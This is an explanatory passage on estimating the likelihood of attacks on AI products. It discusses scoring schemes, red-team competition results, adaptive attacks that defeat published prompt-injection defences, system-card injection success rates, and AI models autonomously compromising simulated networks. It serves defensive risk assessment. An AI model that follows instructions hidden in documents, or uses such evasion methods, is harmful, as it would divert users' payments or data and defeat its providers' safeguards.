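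The chance that an attempted attack succeeds depends partly on the attacker's patience. Against the same defences, an attacker who waits until success is nearly certain will make fewer attempts than an impatient one, but a larger share of them will succeed.

Past success rates can mislead even when the records are complete. Brown and Cox gave these invented figures for two types of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
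|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups, and A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who has only the totals would strengthen the defences against A. If that pushes everyone towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. The provider of a chatbot could make the same mistake if skilled researchers attack it mainly through the chat window while amateurs copy hidden-text tricks from the internet, because hidden text would then look like the lesser problem in the provider's logs.

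These examples show that frequencies can mislead, but not that they usually do. Terrorism is also an extreme case, with few attackers, long planning and little data. Much of the crime against software comes from large numbers of people running the same tools against any system that responds, and their combined behaviour probably changes more slowly than any one person's. Car thieves choose their targets and adapt to new locks, yet insurers can price theft by revising their premiums as claims come in.

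### Estimates that allow for adaptation

An assessor can avoid predicting what attackers will choose to do by making the estimate conditional on their access, preparation time and number of attempts. A 5% likelihood of a fraudulent payment depends on what fraudsters decide to do, but a tester can check the claim that an outsider with no account, a week to prepare and 100 attempts has a 5% chance of getting a payment through. This conditional estimate stays valid when attackers change their targets, though not when they get better tools. The number of attempts is still uncertain, but the assessor can calculate the result for several values and see whether the decision changes.

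Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. Suppose 100 fraudsters a year attack the customers of the invoice assistant. Hidden text works 20% of the time and taking over a supplier's mailbox works 5% of the time, so they all use hidden text. The provider can afford one of two measures. A filter would cut the success rate of hidden text to 2% and leave the mailbox route at 5%. A phone call to the supplier whenever bank details change would cut both to 4%. The phone call is the better choice because the fraudsters would respond to the filter by switching to mailboxes, where they would succeed five times a year, compared with four under the phone call. If the provider went by last year's attacks, it would expect all 100 fraudsters to keep using hidden text and only two to get past the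 filter, so it would choose the filter.

Such a model needs figures for what attackers want, what they know and the resources each route takes, and a provider usually has to guess these. Brown and Cox suggested considering the whole range of attack probabilities that fits what the defender knows, and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In their main example, an attacker can use plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 by defending against only the plan that is used, or to 200,000 for either plan by defending against both. If the attacker can't learn anything more, plan B is the obvious choice and the defender should defend only against it. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they will switch to A the 40% of the time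 that it won't. Defending against both plans then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B.

The remaining option is to revise the estimate often. In *Cyber Resilience Act Risk Management*, a white paper from the German research centre ATHENE, Arzt, Gkoktsis and colleagues (2025) read the CRA as requiring manufacturers to update their estimates of likelihood and severity during the support period. Revision works against attackers who change their methods over months, but it's too slow for one who tries 40 versions of a hidden instruction in an afternoon, so the original estimate has to allow for that kind of adaptation.

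Cox's argument is a good reason not to treat the past success rate of attacks as a fixed property of a product. It is a much weaker objection to an estimate made for an attacker with a stated level of skill, access and number of attempts. Estimates of the chance that an attack will succeed are still more reliable than estimates of the chance that someone will attempt one, which many standards leave out.

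### Rating how easy an attack is

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Its evaluators rate the "attack potential" that an attack requires, which is roughly the effort and resources an attacker would need. They use the scheme's handbook, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), to give points for five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. A total of up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and anything higher is Beyond High.

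A certificate states how strong an attacker the product can resist. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that hosts the country's certification body, gives the example of a vulnerability assessment at level AVA_VAN.2. This assessment assures resistance to attackers with Basic potential and doesn't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. A product can pass even if well-funded criminals are sure to attack it, because the rating doesn't account for how likely an attack is.

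The car-industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 applies the same factors to "attack feasibility", how easy an attack is for a given attacker. An annex suggests these points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
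| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

More points mean a harder attack. Feasibility is high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more.

Suppose that designing a sticker to make a car misread a speed-limit sign takes a month (4 points), an expert (6), confidential details of the software (7) and specialised equipment (4). Putting the sticker on a sign is easy, so the window of opportunity adds 1 point. The total is 22, which makes feasibility low. If the expert then publishes the pattern, a layman can print it at home the same day. The total falls to 1 and feasibility becomes high, although the car has not changed. The rating is therefore sound only if the assessor scores the easiest version of the attack that anyone is likely to make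 available while the car is on the road.

Software companies more often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains. It scores the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Version 4 has five exploitability metrics:

- attack vector: network, adjacent network, local or physical
- attack complexity: low or high
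- attack requirements, meaning special conditions in the target system: none or present
- privileges the attacker needs beforehand: none, low or high
- user interaction: none, passive or active

According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, a vulnerability's score falls if it is confirmed that nobody has exploited the vulnerability or published code for doing so. Users can also adjust the score for their own safeguards and for how much they depend on the vulnerable system. The specification uses separate metrics for impact.

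The invoice assistant and the recipe app score nearly the same on all of these scales. An attacker can get hidden text into both over a network, with little skill and no account. The main difference is that a user has to paste the web page into the recipe app, whereas invoices arrive without any action by the user. An assessor who uses ease of attack in place of likelihood therefore misses that an attacker has nothing to gain from the recipe app, which is the main reason an attack on it is unlikely. A rough separate rating for motive, even on a three-level scale, would capture most of what ease of attack leaves out.

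### Predicting attempts from data

Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), another FIRST project, gives every vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue a probability that somebody will exploit it in the next 30 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits* dates the fourth version of EPSS to March 2025. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a NIST white paper, describes EPSS as a machine-learning model with several thousand inputs. Security companies supply the training data from sensors on their customers' networks.

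The sensors record evidence that someone tried to exploit a vulnerability, whether or not the attempt succeeded. EPSS thus estimates the chance of an attempt, which the scales for ease of attack leave out. But it covers attempts anywhere the sensors can detect them, so a score of 10% doesn't mean that a particular company has a 10% chance of an attack.

EPSS also leaves out whether anyone has exploited the vulnerability before. Its maintainers found that including this input made the model rely too much on the past and predict less accurately. Omitting it, however, makes scores too low for vulnerabilities that attackers already use. Mell and Spring explain that past exploitation shows the vulnerability is useful to attackers, who can build a working tool for it and reach it in real systems. Attackers have little reason to stop using the tool once they have built it.

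Mell and Spring proposed a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) to estimate the probability that somebody has already exploited a vulnerability. They take the EPSS score at the start of each 30-day window since publication and combine the scores as

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − EPSS₁)(1 − EPSS₂)…(1 − EPSSₙ),

with a reduced weight for an incomplete final window. This is the repeated-attempt formula with a different p for each month. They write "at least" because EPSS scores are too low once exploitation has begun. One of their examples is a flaw in SupportCandy, a plugin for the website software WordPress. Over 20 windows its score never rose above 0.16, and for most of them it was 0.06 or less, but the combined probability was 0.70.

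LEV has the same weakness as the formula. The monthly scores come from one model assessing one vulnerability, so an error in one month will probably recur in the next. If the true chance is 2% a month and EPSS puts it at 5%, after 20 months LEV gives 64% instead of the correct 33%. Mell and Spring acknowledge that the equation could amplify errors in this way if it wrongly assumes independence. They also say its margin of error is unknown, because testing it would require data on exploitation that isn't public.

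LEV is more useful for counting exploited vulnerabilities than for finding them. Mell and Spring estimated that attackers had exploited about 1,006, or 1.5%, of the 66,125 vulnerabilities published since March 2023. But even with a threshold as low as 0.1, LEV identified no more than 60% of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Each low-probability vulnerability is unlikely to be exploited, but there are so many of them that attackers will still exploit a fair number.

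EPSS and LEV help mainly with the ordinary software around an AI model, such as the library that opens the invoice files. Language models' general tendency to follow hidden instructions has no CVE entry, although some flaws in particular products do. How often people try to exploit this tendency, and how often they succeed, has to be measured separately.

### The FDA's case for exploitability

In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, tells manufacturers to base their security assessments on exploitability rather than historical probability. Exploitability means the ability to exploit vulnerabilities in the device or the system around it. The FDA reasons that security failures are hard to predict because they can be intentional or unintentional, so manufacturers can't quantify the likelihood of an incident from past data or modelling. It contrasts this approach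 with ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, and recommends a separate security assessment alongside the safety one.

Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case and add appropriate controls, or justify a lower exploitability rating for the device's whole life. The FDA expects exploitability to rise over time. A vulnerability that a hired tester can exploit today will probably be easier for criminals to exploit in later years, when the manufacturer may also find it harder to change the device. The FDA wants manufacturers to design out all vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue, because attackers are already using them.

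The guidance also recommends that manufacturers assume an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter the traffic on it. The manufacturer of the clinic's scan-reading software would therefore treat it as feasible for an attacker to alter a scan on its way from the scanner, even if nobody has ever reported such an attack. An estimate based on past incidents would put the likelihood near zero.

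The FDA's claim that nobody can quantify likelihood from historical data is too strong for software in general, because EPSS does so every day. But EPSS depends on sensors that observe attacks on widely used software at many companies. No comparable record exists for a scan reader used in 200 clinics, so the FDA's advice is sensible for such a device. The advice doesn't remove the need to forecast, though, because a manufacturer that justifies a lower rating for a device's whole life has to predict what attackers will be able to do in ten years.

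### Inferring feasibility from code repositories

Ratings for ease of attack still depend on who does the rating. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, propose deriving them from files that anyone can inspect. Their method starts from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems and defences against them. An assessor looks for evidence of security controls in a project's repository, such as a file that fixes the versions of its components, and scores each control from 0 to 3. Fixed rules turn these scores into a feasibility level from 0 to 3 for each attack technique. If any core defence against a technique is missing, its feasibility is 3, the highest level.

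They tried this on five open-source projects and 54 techniques. The full framework has 62 controls, but they scored only the 15 for which a public repository could contain evidence. They then recalculated the results as if each project had the strongest version of up to eight of those controls. An overall index multiplies feasibility by impact for each technique and adds up the results, with a maximum of 324.

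| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at feasibility 3, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe (runs models on server clusters) | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM (runs language models) | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| TorchServe (runs PyTorch models) | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Ultralytics (detects objects in images) | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| cassava-example (classifies cassava leaves) | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

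The index fell by 7% to 18%, but every project still had techniques at the highest level because the added controls did not include all the core defences. The researchers also made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatic list of software components and an automatic code scan. In each copy, one of 54 techniques moved from level 1 to level 0.

A second assessor rescored two of the projects and gave the same score for 60% of the controls, and nearly all the other scores differed by one level. The results also depend heavily on how the rules combine the controls. When Huang and colleagues treated every control linked to a defence as essential, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements. They used a solver to prove that the rules always produce a rating and that a stronger control never raises feasibility. This proof rules out certain mistakes in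 the rules, but it can't show that attackers find a technique rated 3 easier than one rated 1.

Huang and colleagues count missing evidence as a missing control, so a company that keeps its incident plan on an internal server gets no credit for it. They chose this rule to be cautious and say that it may overstate feasibility. They also say that their feasibility level is not a probability. They assume that an attacker with the necessary access can keep trying, and they don't model how often attackers try or how they adapt.

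Huang and colleagues set the impact of every technique on every project to 2 ("major"), because they couldn't tell from a repository where people use the software. The index is therefore twice the sum of the feasibility levels. The project cassava-example, a demonstration program for sorting pictures of leaves, scores worst of the five, although an attack on it would probably harm hardly anyone. vLLM scores much better, yet a bank may be using it to run an assistant that can move customers' money. Huang and colleagues say that in real use the system's owner should supply or confirm the impact levels. Without those levels, the index can show whether one project's controls are improving, but not which project most needs protection.

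## What is known about attacks on AI products

Testers can measure how often an attack works by attacking running systems, but not by scoring a code repository, as Huang and colleagues did. Researchers and AI companies have published many such measurements since 2025. There is much less evidence on how often criminals try to attack AI products.

### A public competition to break AI agents

The largest public test ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make AI agents break their own rules. The sponsors included several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as that of a medical clerk with access to patients' records.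 They didn't know which model they were attacking, but they learned quickly whether an attack had worked and could revise it.

In the study by Zou and colleagues, attackers made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Zou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions rather than attempts. An assessor who used 12.7% as the single-attempt probability in the repeated-attempt formula would overestimate the danger several times over.

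The success rate also depended heavily on how the attack reached the agent. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. When the goal was a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised purchase, hidden attacks succeeded in 36.8% of sessions. The last figure best fits the invoice assistant, which reads strangers' documents and acts on them.

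Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With a single attack, the models violated their rules in 20% to 60% of the tested behaviours, and with ten attacks most models failed on nearly all of them. These rates are far above 3.4% because the set contains only attacks that had already succeeded. They are still relevant to real products because attackers share what works. Attacks that beat the more resistant models also tended to beat the weaker ones. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack, so a provider can't assume that upgrading to one will make its product safer.

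A smaller contest in September 2025 gives some idea of how well layered defences work. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final one, which had several defences in sequence. Even so, more than 70 people got past those defences within ten days.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

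Many published defences looked much more effective before anyone designed attacks specifically to beat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get a model to break its rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

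The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Some of these adaptive attacks were automated, with a program that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to propose a better one. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. One defence, Spotlighting, marks parts of the text so that the model can tell whose instructions to follow. Attacks from a fixed public list succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four separate filters still let 71% of attacks through.

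Keeping a defence's design secret helped only a little. The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and compares the model's actions in the two runs. The automated attack beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing their rates across defences, because the tests differed. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Their figures are therefore closer to an upper limit for a determined expert than to an estimate for an ordinary fraudster. They still think filters are worth having because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. If most attackers copy old tricks from the internet, a filter that experts can easily beat may prevent most of a product's yearly losses from attacks.

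People were better attackers than programs in late 2025. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. A provider that tests its product only with automated tools may therefore underestimate how often attacks succeed, though the gap between people and programs may have narrowed as attackers' models have improved.

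### Success rates in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a report that an AI company publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives prompt-injection results in its system cards by number of attempts, the form an assessor needs.

| Test | Model | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
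| Agent operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Newer benchmark for hidden instructions | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
| Newer benchmark for hidden instructions | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |

Only the last two rows can be compared directly, because they use the same benchmark, which Anthropic built with Gray Swan and the British and American government testing institutes. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. The chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts fell by almost two thirds from Opus 4.8, whose card came out in May, to Opus 5, whose *System Card* (2026) Anthropic published in July. The fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 is much larger, but part of it comes from the change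 of test.

These are no longer the newest models. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the newer benchmark, and on 9 November it released two more models (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The Opus 4.5 figures in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* can also be used to check the repeated-attempt formula. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success per attempt would grow to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because nearly every attack in the set failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. An assessor should therefore use the measured rate for a realistic number of attempts, where one exists, instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

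Where an agent works can matter more than which model it uses. The news site VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer screen, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with added safeguards. Three months later, VentureBeat reported that single attempts on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards around the model. The attacker in the later test adapted to the model and may have been stronger, so the higher rate doesn't prove that the newer model was less secure when coding.

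Anthropic's earlier browser tests show a similar effect. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5. With the improved safeguards, these rates were 1.9% and 1.4%. The provider of a browser agent would therefore have prevented more attacks by adding the safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 than by switching to Opus 4.5 without them. This is a good reason to test the whole product rather than rely on the model card.

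The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios. The success rate in use could still be higher. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes in 129 scenarios about one time in 20, and attackers don't choose their attacks at random. The newer benchmark has a further weakness because its 1,130 attacks appear to be a fixed set, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong because they were tested against fixed sets. Opus 5 improves on Opus 4.8 against known kinds of attack, but a provider should expect a patient attacker to succeed more than 2% of the time.

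### How often people attack AI products

Public records are much less informative about attempts. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, is probably the best-known collection. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. But the database covers any harm that involves AI, including faked videos and bad advice from chatbots that nobody had attacked. It also doesn't count the products in use, so nobody can calculate an attack rate from that total.

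Vulnerability catalogues record that an attack is possible, not that anyone has carried it out. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an outsider extract a company's data by sending an email. The flaw has a CVE number and a critical severity rating. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and reported no affected customers. The catalogue entry is therefore not a record of an attack, but someone could still try the same thing on a similar product.

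Some of the best-documented real attacks on AI products used conventional methods rather than fooling a model. In May 2025 CISA added Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, because attackers were exploiting a missing login check to run their own code. That August, thieves used stolen access tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, to copy data from hundreds of companies' customer databases. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a provider who tests only for prompt injection may miss the attacks that criminals find easiest.

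Surveys disagree widely on how many organisations have had an AI breach. IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% didn't know whether they had had one. In a 2025 survey by HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, 74% of IT leaders were sure their organisation had suffered an AI breach in the previous year. IBM's figure should have been higher, because its sample contained only organisations with breaches. The most likely explanation is that the surveys used different definitions of an AI breach. HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in a high number. Neither survey gives a breach rate for individual products, because a large company may run dozens of AI products and a small one may run a single chatbot.

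All these sources probably miss many attacks, partly because victims may not know that an AI product was involved. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University's *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study for the British government, included interviews with five client companies in insurance, banking and media. Some did not know that they used AI or what risks came with it, and the others knew but lacked the expertise to assess those risks. The researchers also found few real cases, and their 23 case studies mix actual attacks with demonstrations. The study is old for this field, but the difficulty persists. If a poisoned invoice causes an AI product to divert a payment, for example, the accounts department may blame a clerk or a typing error.

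Nearly half of the respondents in HiddenLayer's survey said their company had chosen not to report an AI-related incident for fear of damage to its reputation. Even less is known about failed attacks, because few companies log them and hardly any publish them. The EU's new reporting duties should eventually produce better data on successful attacks, but they will not cover failed ones.

### Why a test rate is not a yearly probability

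Suppose that the invoice assistant has 1,000 customers and that attacks on it in a test succeed within 15 attempts 2% of the time, as for Opus 5. If fraudsters target ten customers in a year and make 15 attempts on each, the provider should expect 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. If they target all 1,000, it should expect 20 a year, even though the test result is the same.

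The 2% test rate may also be wrong for the product. Contestants and test programs find out quickly whether an attack has worked, but a fraudster who sends an invoice and receives no money may never learn why. Real products also have checks outside the model, such as a cap on payments, so a model that follows a hidden instruction doesn't always cause a loss. Both differences make the test rate too high. The rate is too low for attackers who seek out the customers with the weakest settings or design new attacks for this product, and these errors don't reliably cancel out.

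The provider can use its own records to narrow the range of plausible attempts. For example, it could count the incoming invoices that contain hidden instructions, whether or not the assistant follows them.

### How fast the estimate moves

Estimates of attackers' abilities can go out of date within months. The AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into and take over simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Institute staff say the attack involves 32 steps across about 20 machines, and estimate that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

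By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that this model had 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

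The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not measure the chance that an OpenAI customer could break into a real company. It is more useful for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

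Results on real software are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities, reports that Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the hardest class.

Attackers can do some tasks without the newest models. The AI Security Institute has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The Decoder reported that tasks both models in a pair solved reliably cost about $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, or about 45 times less. A company can block a criminal's account or add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

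Criminals and spies are already using AI tools to carry out attacks. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which AI did nearly all of the work, and suspected Chinese attacks on several government organisations in one Asian country in August 2026. These attacks were made with AI and don't count as attacks on AI products, but the same tools can search an AI product for weaknesses.

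### What cheaper attacks mean for products already sold

When attacks get cheaper, the chance of success rises and so does the number of targets worth attacking. Suppose an attempted break-in takes 20 hours of expert work at $100 an hour and succeeds one time in ten. The attacker spends $20,000 on average for each success, so a target has to be worth more than that. At $168 per attempt, with the same chance of success, the threshold falls to $1,680. A two-person company that was not worth attacking by hand is now a reasonable target. Providers who gave their product a low likelihood of attack because its customers were too small to interest criminals should revise that estimate first.

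The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning on 25 June about cyberattacks that use AI. The warning was for banks and their supervisors, but much of its reasoning applies to any product with software in it. The most capable models can turn a newly found vulnerability into a working attack in minutes or hours, which used to take human experts days or weeks. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. This delay protects users only if attackers do not find the same flaw in the meantime, which is less likely when anyone with a capable model can look for it.

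The European Systemic Risk Board also expects models to find more vulnerabilities than companies can repair safely. A bank normally tests each update before installing it, because a faulty update can stop payments just as an attack can. If dozens of critical updates arrive in a short time, the bank has to leave some vulnerabilities open or test less. A clinic whose doctors rely on a scan reader every day faces the same choice.

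Among products already in use, ratings are most likely to be out of date if they assumed that attackers would need rare expertise or several months of work. Ratings that depend on the attacker needing physical access, or on a payment limit in ordinary code, should stay accurate for longer.

### The case that AI helps defenders

Defenders can use the same models, and in some ways they have an advantage over attackers. A provider has its own source code, can test before release and can protect every customer with one fix. At a few hundred dollars per run, even a small company could have a model attack its product before each major update. The AI Security Institute tried something similar on a test copy of its own research platform. In two weeks, its staff and a range of models found several real problems, including a previously unknown configuration error that would have let an attacker impersonate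 other users. The staff then fixed them.

If defenders find most of the flaws first, software could end up harder to attack than before these models existed. The European Systemic Risk Board expects the models to strengthen defence gradually over the next few years, but thinks attackers will gain more in the short to medium term. Attackers can use a new model the day they get it, whereas defenders have to test patches, keep services running and satisfy regulators. Much of the cost of defence is also fixed, so it burdens small firms most.

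That timing seems plausible for the economy as a whole, but it will differ greatly between products. The provider of a hosted invoice assistant can replace the model for every customer in a day, and may lower attackers' success rate just by moving to the next version. The maker of a scan reader installed in 200 clinics has to get a repair tested and installed in each one, and attackers can start with the clinics that are slowest to install it.

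## Combining likelihood and impact

After estimating how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, an assessor has to combine the two estimates into one risk level. The methods differ mainly in how much information they need. A matrix needs only a word for each estimate, such as "likely" and "severe". An ordinal product replaces the words with numbers and multiplies them. An attack tree also needs the routes and steps by which an attack could succeed, and an expected loss needs actual probabilities and loss amounts.

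### Looking up a risk in a matrix

A risk matrix is a table with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of impact along the other. Its designer assigns a risk level to each cell in advance. The assessor rates likelihood and impact, then reads the risk level from the matching cell.

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) used a matrix to compare four protocols, or sets of rules for how AI agents communicate. MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data, while Agora, ANP and Google's A2A connect agents to each other. The researchers listed 12 weaknesses, such as missing identity checks when a new tool registers. For each protocol, they rated the likelihood and impact of each weakness from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two ratings. A product of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 means medium, and 6 or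 9 means high. They used the product only to find the right cell in the matrix, not as a measurement.

Anbiaee and colleagues rated MCP and Agora mostly high risk, A2A mostly medium, and ANP somewhat lower, largely because ANP verifies agents' identities cryptographically. No protocol was low on everything. They had few public deployments to study, so they based the ratings on the specifications and checked whether each security control was mandatory, optional or absent. The ratings therefore compare designs and don't measure how often the protocols are attacked. The impact ratings also have to assume some typical use, because a protocol has no intended use of its own.

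With only three risk levels, many different risks share a label. If most of MCP's weaknesses are "high", its developers can't tell from the label which to fix first. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

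*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) illustrates the last problem with two fuel leaks, rated on a matrix from a US military safety standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both happen often enough to get the top frequency rating. The first leak is rated a medium risk because an ounce counts as negligible, while the second is rated high. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

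Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain his example in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*. The matrix splits frequency and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into "low" and "high" at 0.5. It rates a hazard's risk as low if both are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are high. Suppose that every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65, so it is rated medium, though the product of the two is 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 has a frequency of 0.40, so it is rated low, though the product is 0.14. In this example, every hazard rated medium has a smaller product than every hazard rated low.

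Vatanpour and colleagues tested this on data about 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The severe infections, such as HIV, were rare and the mild ones were common, as Cox's example requires. Every infection the matrix rated medium still posed a larger risk than every one it rated low. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding invented data points that followed the same trend. But none of the 12 infections reached the two highest risk categories, so the data tested only part of the matrix. The "low" category alone covered a thousandfold range of risk. The researchers concluded that a matrix should "inform, but not drive decision-making".

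### Multiplying the ratings

Many schemes multiply likelihood by impact to get a risk score. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) rates each from 1 to 5. An attack gets a 1 for likelihood if it takes significant resources and no public tools exist, and a 5 if automated tools let almost anyone carry it out. Impact ranges from a negligible loss of quality to a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data. A risk score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low.

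In a test of the scheme, a chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The testers wrote 50 attacks and ran each three times, and 80% of the runs succeeded. They rated likelihood 4 and impact 5, for a score of 20, or critical. They then stripped formatting codes from the emails and placed each email between markers so that the model would treat it as plain text. The success rate fell to 15%, so they lowered the likelihood to 2 and the score to 10, or medium. The published 15% must be rounded, since 15% of 150 runs is 22.5.

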